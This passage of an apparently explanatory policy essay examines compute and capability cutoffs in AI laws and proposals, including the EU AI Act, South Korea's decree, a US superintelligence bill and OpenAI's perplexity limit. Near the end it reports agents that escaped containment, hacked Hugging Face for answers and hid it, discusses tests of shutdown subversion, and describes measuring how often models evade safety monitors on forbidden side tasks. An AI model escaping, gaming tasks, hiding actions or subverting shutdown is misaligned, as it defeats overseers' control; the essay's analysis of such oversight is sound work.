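The cumulative totals reach 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and 81 above 10<sup>26</sup> by the end of 2028. They aren't directly comparable with the relative threshold's 14 to 16 models a year. If models stayed covered once they qualified, the relative threshold would add about 60 over the four years, compared with 81 for 10<sup>26</sup> and 142 for 10<sup>25</sup>. More importantly, the yearly number stays flat under the relative threshold but keeps rising under the fixed ones.

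The flat trend comes largely from the assumptions. Let *T* be all the compute that goes into training released models in a year, and *s* the share that the largest model uses. The largest model then uses *sT*. Kumar and Manning assume that about 90% of *T* goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and a typical one of these uses about *sT*/3.2. The number of such models is therefore roughly

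0.9*T* ÷ (*sT*/3.2) = 2.9/*s*

*T* cancels out, so the number of models doesn't depend on how fast total compute grows. It depends heavily on *s*, with about 6 models if the largest used half of all training compute and about 58 if it used 5%. The forecast draws *s* from the same range every year from 2025 to 2028, so the median should be stable.

The historical counts are less steady. The database that Kumar and Manning used contains 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35 models. A regulator could reasonably expect the relative threshold to keep the number from growing rapidly, but would still need enough staff to handle twice the median number of models.

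A compute threshold does not measure competence. Ho and colleagues estimate that reaching a given capability takes about six times less compute each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> the next and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after. A threshold that stays at 10<sup>26</sup> therefore corresponds to more capability each year, even as it covers more models. It is not fixed in any of the three senses unless society's defences happen to improve at the same pace.

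A compute threshold can also miss the models it was designed to catch. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. The disclosure also suggests that forecasts of how many models will pass 10<sup>26</sup> may be too high, if other developers have become as efficient with compute.

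### Revising the cutoff every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose resetting a capability cutoff every six months. At each review, the authority would replace saturated benchmarks, update the test instructions and decide which models now count as the most advanced. It would then place the cutoff between the weakest model in that group and the strongest model outside it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that a model can drop out of scope without changing. Suppose a review removed GPT-4o from the most advanced group and made o1-preview the new weakest member. The cutoff could then rise from 0.99 to as much as 2.79, and GPT-4o's developer would no longer have the extra duties, even though the model still gave the same answers. In theory the cutoff could also fall, but they consider this unlikely while capabilities keep improving.

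The procedure suits an EU category meant for the most advanced models. But the authority has to decide which models are the most advanced before it can place the cutoff, so the test scores matter less than they seem to. The cutoff is then mainly used to classify models that appear before the next review. For a rule about generality, the procedure would give odd results, because a review could put GPT-4o below the cutoff even though the model would be just as general as before.

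### The case for letting a cutoff rise

The usual argument for a rising cutoff is that it limits the work for regulators and small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that rises over time to cover only a few frontier systems. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that over 200 notable models will have passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2030, although the threshold was meant for a handful. She calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and wants a capability-based definition that changes as the technology advances.

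American export controls on supercomputers show how a fixed cutoff can become badly outdated. In the 1990s, the government defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed, so officials had to raise the limit repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete too, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

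AI cutoffs could become outdated faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights matched the cyber capabilities the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier. A cutoff at the level of today's best models might therefore apply within a year to models that anyone can copy, and those models would be much harder to control.

Regulators would have a more principled reason to raise a cutoff if they had learned more about the models that would then fall below it. *Legal Considerations* describes an American law on toxic chemicals that requires a licence for any substance not on an official list of known substances. AI models could similarly leave the frontier category once regulators understood their capabilities and risks. Unlike a frontier-relative cutoff, this rule would not exempt a model merely because a competitor had released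 a better one. But understanding a model doesn't make it safe, and regulators might learn that it is more dangerous than they had thought.

### What a rising cutoff lets through

A regulator that raises a cutoff to reduce its workload accepts more risk, because it exempts systems it once considered capable enough to regulate. Heim and Koessler point out that as computing gets cheaper, more developers cross a compute threshold, but a model trained with that much compute is no less risky.

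Some AI companies face a similar problem when they measure the marginal risk of their own models, meaning the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a frozen baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest AI models already available. With the second baseline, every new model can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. If each release may add up to 10% to the risk from the models before it, seven releases can raise the risk by about 95% (1.1<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1.95), all of which the frozen baseline would show.

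GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies' safety policies let them weaken safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that the danger already exists, so one more source adds little. GovAI objects that companies can misjudge a competitor's model, and that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. A single careless company could also lead many others to lower their standards at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies use different baselines, which makes a gradual rise in total risk harder to notice.

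These arguments about risk assessments apply equally to a frontier-relative cutoff, where one company's release can relax the rules for every company behind it. How much this matters depends on the harm. Kumar and Manning observe that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, another company's release of a better model doesn't remove that danger. But if the danger is that attackers will have better AI than defenders, it may shrink once defenders have the better model.

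A regulator with too many systems to supervise can also keep the cutoff where it is and reduce the duties for some models. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter requirements for less risky models as an alternative to excluding them. For example, an authority could require basic reporting for every general system and reserve expensive outside audits for the strongest.

### Who may revise a fixed cutoff

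Even a cutoff meant to stay fixed needs someone with the power to revise it, if only to replace its tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise compute thresholds quickly, but notes that this power doesn't settle how an expert panel would choose a new value. It suggests using capability benchmarks to recalibrate the threshold. To keep a compute threshold at the same level of capability, regulators would have to divide it by about six each year, based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

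The evidence needed, and who should judge it, depend on the reason for the change. Testing specialists can decide whether a new test is as hard as the old one. A claim that models at the cutoff have become less dangerous needs evidence from outside the test, such as how often attacks succeed and how well institutions cope with them. How much risk to accept is a political question, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to answer it. AI companies have much of the technical knowledge, but they benefit directly from a higher cutoff.

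A staff shortage is a valid reason to raise a cutoff, but it is not evidence about risk. A regulator who raises a cutoff for this reason should say so, because otherwise the public may assume that someone has found the exempted models to be safe.

Regulators may also be too slow to update a cutoff. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that criteria based on a model's characteristics may quickly become outdated, and that empowering a regulator to update them may also be difficult. In the United States, the normal procedure for changing a regulation takes several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations*, so an agency could easily miss a six-month deadline. A cutoff that moves automatically would avoid this delay, but Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override it as they learn which models are risky.

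Another approach is to keep the cutoffs fixed and set conditions for crossing them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become much more competent without its loss crossing the limit.

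## How laws and proposed limits word the cutoff

Laws and policy proposals usually state the comparison behind a cutoff in a few words, then either leave others to measure it or substitute a number that is easier to check, such as training compute.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. The Act does not define "competently". The phrase refers to tasks but not to a reference group, so a pass mark fits it best, but it does not rule out a human percentile or a comparison with other models.

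To apply the words literally, an assessor would need a list of tasks, a pass mark for each, and a number of tasks that counts as "wide". The Act contains none of these. One of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not legally binding) gives a simpler test, under which a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learned from a large amount of data by predicting hidden parts of it.

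In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that use a different shortcut. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A language model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data would use about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and qualify. With 1.5 trillion tokens it would use 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> and fall short, although users might not notice a difference between the two versions.

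Here compute stands in for competence, and the type of output stands in for breadth. Both have limits, as the Commission's own examples show. In one, a model is trained to transcribe speech using 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It produces text and used ten times the required compute, but the Commission would not call it general-purpose because it does only a narrow set of tasks. Hard cases therefore still depend on the undefined words in Article 3(63).

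### A protein model as a hard case

ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, is harder to classify than a transcription model. Given part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, ESM3 fills in the rest. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, and its training took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The recital and the guidelines point in opposite directions. ESM3 has 98 times the parameters that the recital asks for, and it learned by predicting hidden parts of its data. It also has ten times the compute that the guidelines ask for, but it produces proteins, not language, images or video. (Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, so a determined lawyer could call its output text.)

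ESM3 could be called general because it does several jobs that used to need separate programs. It can predict a protein's shape from its sequence, design a sequence to fit a shape, and describe what a protein does. Other companies can also build it into tools for designing drugs or industrial enzymes. The argument against calling it general is that all these jobs concern proteins. ESM3 could look broad when measured against a detailed list of biological tasks, but it would look extremely narrow against a list of broad cognitive domains.

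Measuring competence more carefully wouldn't settle whether ESM3 is general. No person can write out a working new protein unaided, so a human percentile would put ESM3 above everyone at that task. It would score nothing on a test of reasoning in English, because it cannot read the questions. Excluding it seems the more natural reading of "a wide range of distinct tasks", but that would not show that it is safe. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, did not need to decide whether a protein model was general, because it set a separate reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, against 10<sup>26</sup> for other models.

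### The "most advanced" models

The AI Act's higher cutoff is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers have extra duties. It depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This cutoff is model-referenced, but the definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced. Suppose the four best models score 90, 88, 80 and 75. A new model needs 88 to match the weakest of the most advanced models if only the top two count, and 75 if all four do.

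Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. An assessor can start from the developer's training records, which is much easier than testing capabilities. But the capabilities required by the definition rise as the best models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed, so the threshold matches the definition less well over time. Kumar and Manning expect well over 100 models to exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, which is hard to reconcile with a category meant for the most advanced models.

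The Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Under Article 51, the changes are meant to make the thresholds "reflect the state of the art", and the reasons for a change include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. These instructions can conflict. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but it may need to rise to keep the category for the most advanced models.

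The 10<sup>23</sup> figure appears only in guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite itself, but changing the definitions in Article 3 requires new legislation. Two studies for the Commission have proposed ways to measure the cutoffs directly, one with demand levels and the other with a reference model. Neither method is a legal test.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its enforcement decree applies certain safety duties only to systems that meet three conditions. The system must have been trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, use state-of-the-art AI technology, and be able to seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

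A system has to meet all three, whereas the EU's presumption depends only on compute. Three hypothetical models, all capable of severe effects, illustrate the difference.

| Model | Training operations | State of the art? | Korean duties | EU presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No | Yes |
| Q | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No, others have overtaken it | No | Yes |
| R | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes | Yes |

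Model P is realistic, since some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a model would be exempt from the Korean duties however capable or dangerous it was. Model Q is exempt because a competitor released something better. Each extra condition can only remove systems from the list, so the decree avoids burdening unimportant models but misses some important ones.

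Compute is again the easiest condition to check. "State of the art" is relative to the frontier, so an assessor would need to know which benchmarks to use and how far behind the leader a system can be and still qualify. The severity condition is also difficult, because someone has to assess the risks to know whether the law requires them to be identified and assessed.

### "Human cognitive performance" in an American bill

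The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would attach much heavier consequences to its cutoff, including up to 20 years in prison. The full text was not yet public when the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The official summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence partly as capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. An Associated Press report three weeks later, Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

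A system that performs exactly as well as the relevant people would be illegal under the version that bans matching them, but not under the version that bans only exceeding them. Neither version identifies those people, so a system that only matches a typical adult might be banned.

Existing models already qualify on some comparisons but not on others. GPT-6.2 Astra outscores individual people on the everyday questions of Humanity's First Exam, while Claude Fable 5.2 falls short of the human professional on most Remote Labor Index projects. In court, the prosecution and the defence could therefore each cite a result in their favour.

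The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. An assessor would therefore have to test improved versions as well as the one on sale, and would need a limit on how much effort the improvements can take. Connecting a model to better tools over a weekend is presumably easy, and several months of further training by a skilled team probably isn't, but most real cases would fall between these.

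A second definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This is closer to a criterion-referenced test because it specifies a task. Nobody can safely test that task directly, so an assessor would have to infer the ability from smaller ones, such as hacking or persuasion. "Undermining" a government is also a far lower bar than overthrowing one, and a system wouldn't need to be general to meet this definition.

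The ban would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits, including "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", according to a statement from Sanders' office quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Testers can measure shutdown subversion by giving a model a job, ordering it to stop partway through, and counting how often it interferes. But the wording sets no rate of interference above which a model is banned. If a model interferes once in 1,000 runs, testers have a 90% chance of seeing no interference in 100 runs.

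Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement does cite such an incident. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide it.

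The bill's supporters could answer that it is meant to catch such systems, since it would also pause advanced AI development until a new agency has written safety rules. The official summary also has the agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including subverting shutdown commands, which would let a developer repair a model instead of destroying it. This answer is reasonable for the traits, which testers can check one at a time, but a developer still cannot tell from the words "match or exceed" how capable a model may legally be.

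### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

The physicist Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes duties that increase with the number of these properties a system has to a high degree, so generality alone would not trigger the strictest rules.

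| Strong in | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One | AlphaFold (intelligence), GPT-4 (generality) | Few duties, depending on use |
| Two | A broad expert system that takes no long actions by itself | Registration, a safety case and independent audits |
| All three | A broad expert system that works alone for long periods | Advance approval of safety and security plans |

(A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.)

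Each property is tested differently. Strong intelligence is human-referenced because it means roughly matching human experts at what the system does best, and across many tasks if the system is general. Strong generality means having many uses, handling tasks that training did not specifically target, and learning new ones. Strong autonomy means carrying out long, complicated tasks without much human oversight. An assessor would need human experts for comparison, a list of tasks, and a measure such as METR's time horizon, with a cutoff for each.

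Combining the three properties this way keeps a highly capable protein model and a mediocre chatbot out of the strictest group. It also makes a mistake more likely. If an assessor judges each property correctly 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three judgments are correct only 51% of the time.

Aguirre's outright ban uses compute limits rather than these judgments. It applies to systems above 10<sup>27</sup> training operations, or 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in use, until countries agree to lift the limits. The most severe part of his proposal therefore uses the cutoff that is easiest to check, but it has the same weakness as other fixed compute thresholds when algorithms improve.

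### Limits "relative to people"

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman in November 2026, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This wording is human-referenced, but percentiles stop at the best human, so such a limit needs a scale that extends further and a way to express distance on it.

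Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, calling it its "closest approximation of model IQ". The post proposes that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It doesn't propose a value for that threshold, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The calculation takes three steps:

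1. Show the model a text it has not seen, one token at a time. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. Record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.
3. Take the inverse of each recorded probability, and calculate their geometric mean.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The inverses are 2, 4, 8 and 4. Their product is 256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

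Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.

### Whether perplexity compares a model with people

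Perplexity is not a human-referenced score, even though people wrote most of the text that models predict. Calculating it does not require testing people or knowing how well they predict text.

Human scores on next-token prediction are a poor baseline for limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next token worse than even a small version of GPT-3 did. By this measure, AI had surpassed people years before it could do most of their jobs.

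A perplexity limit on a fixed text looks more like a pass mark, but nobody knows how to tell from a perplexity which tasks a system can do. Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.7. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) uses the measure for a different reason. He sees most of AI's abilities as coming from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. On this view, progress on prediction is early evidence of abilities that no one has thought to test.

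This is an advantage over a list of tasks, which can cover only abilities that someone has foreseen. But it suits a warning system better than a definition of generality, because a regulator could not tell a developer which abilities the limit was meant to prevent.

Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns that changing a model's vocabulary changes its perplexity. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, so its perplexity is 4. Their predictions are equally good. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple per-token limit would put Anthropic's models closer to the cutoff. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting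 for this is not hard, and they are right about the arithmetic. If the word in the example has eight letters, both models need half a bit of information per letter.

An assessor would still need one shared text that no developer had used in training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create one fairly easily. They also list four challenges that Pachocki acknowledges, including an "unknown floor". Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Equal reductions in loss may therefore mean very different amounts of progress, depending on that minimum. Going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the remaining avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.60, but only an eighth if it were 0.30.

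*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models, because it rewards confidence as well as accuracy. A model that is right more often can still have worse perplexity if it is very confident when it is wrong.

### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining loss would also have stopped the wrong models. Faisal (2026) gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. They combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

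| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the other three, while a rule against scoring above 140 would have blocked o1 and o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. The extra capability of o1 and o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, which leaves the loss almost unchanged. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

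Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, because a model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, but a higher loss doesn't show that a model is weak. A limit depends on the upper bound. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a generally favourable commentary, similarly observes that in OpenAI's data, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

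In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how fast capability could grow under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Epoch AI estimates that leading models improve each year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At 52% of that rate, models would gain the same amount in just under two years without lowering their perplexity. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to closed models. It may also be too low if a limit were in place, because companies would put more effort into improvements the limit doesn't cover.

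Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily evade the limit by deliberately worsening a model's perplexity. Suppose the limit permits only models with a log-perplexity above 0.70, and a model scores 0.69. If its developer lowers the probability of one token in every thousand from one half to one in a billion, log-perplexity rises by about 0.02, to 0.71. The model is now permitted and nearly as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some real words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks like this, but sometimes to disagree about what counts as a trick, for instance when a company changes its training objective.

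Customers rarely see the perplexity of a half-trained model, so they would not punish this kind of manipulation the way they might punish deliberately poor benchmark results.

A third problem is that companies might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

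These are strong objections to a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI's proposal was somewhat broader. Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and he had already named progress outside pretraining as a challenge. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, provided a competent third party enforces it and companies can add further limits later.

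### What Kaplan would measure instead

According to Faisal, Kaplan wants companies to share their loss figures and to track a capability score for the finished model, the model's ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would check the figures for models the public cannot use. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

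None of the three compares a model directly with a human percentile. The capability score is model-referenced, so a limit of 160 on it would mean no more in human terms than a log-perplexity of 0.69. The research measure compares the speed of progress with and without AI, so an assessor would have to estimate how fast a company would have moved without its AI systems, which nobody can observe directly.

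The test of whether a model can evade monitors comes closest to the concern behind OpenAI's wording. A tester can give a model a forbidden side task and record how often it completes the task without a monitoring system detecting it. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, so if a model evades detection in 20% of runs and a better monitor cuts this to 2%, a 5% limit would block the model until the better monitor was in use. Such a limit would loosen as oversight improved, as Altman and Brockman want, without anyone having to calculate how much smarter than people the model was.
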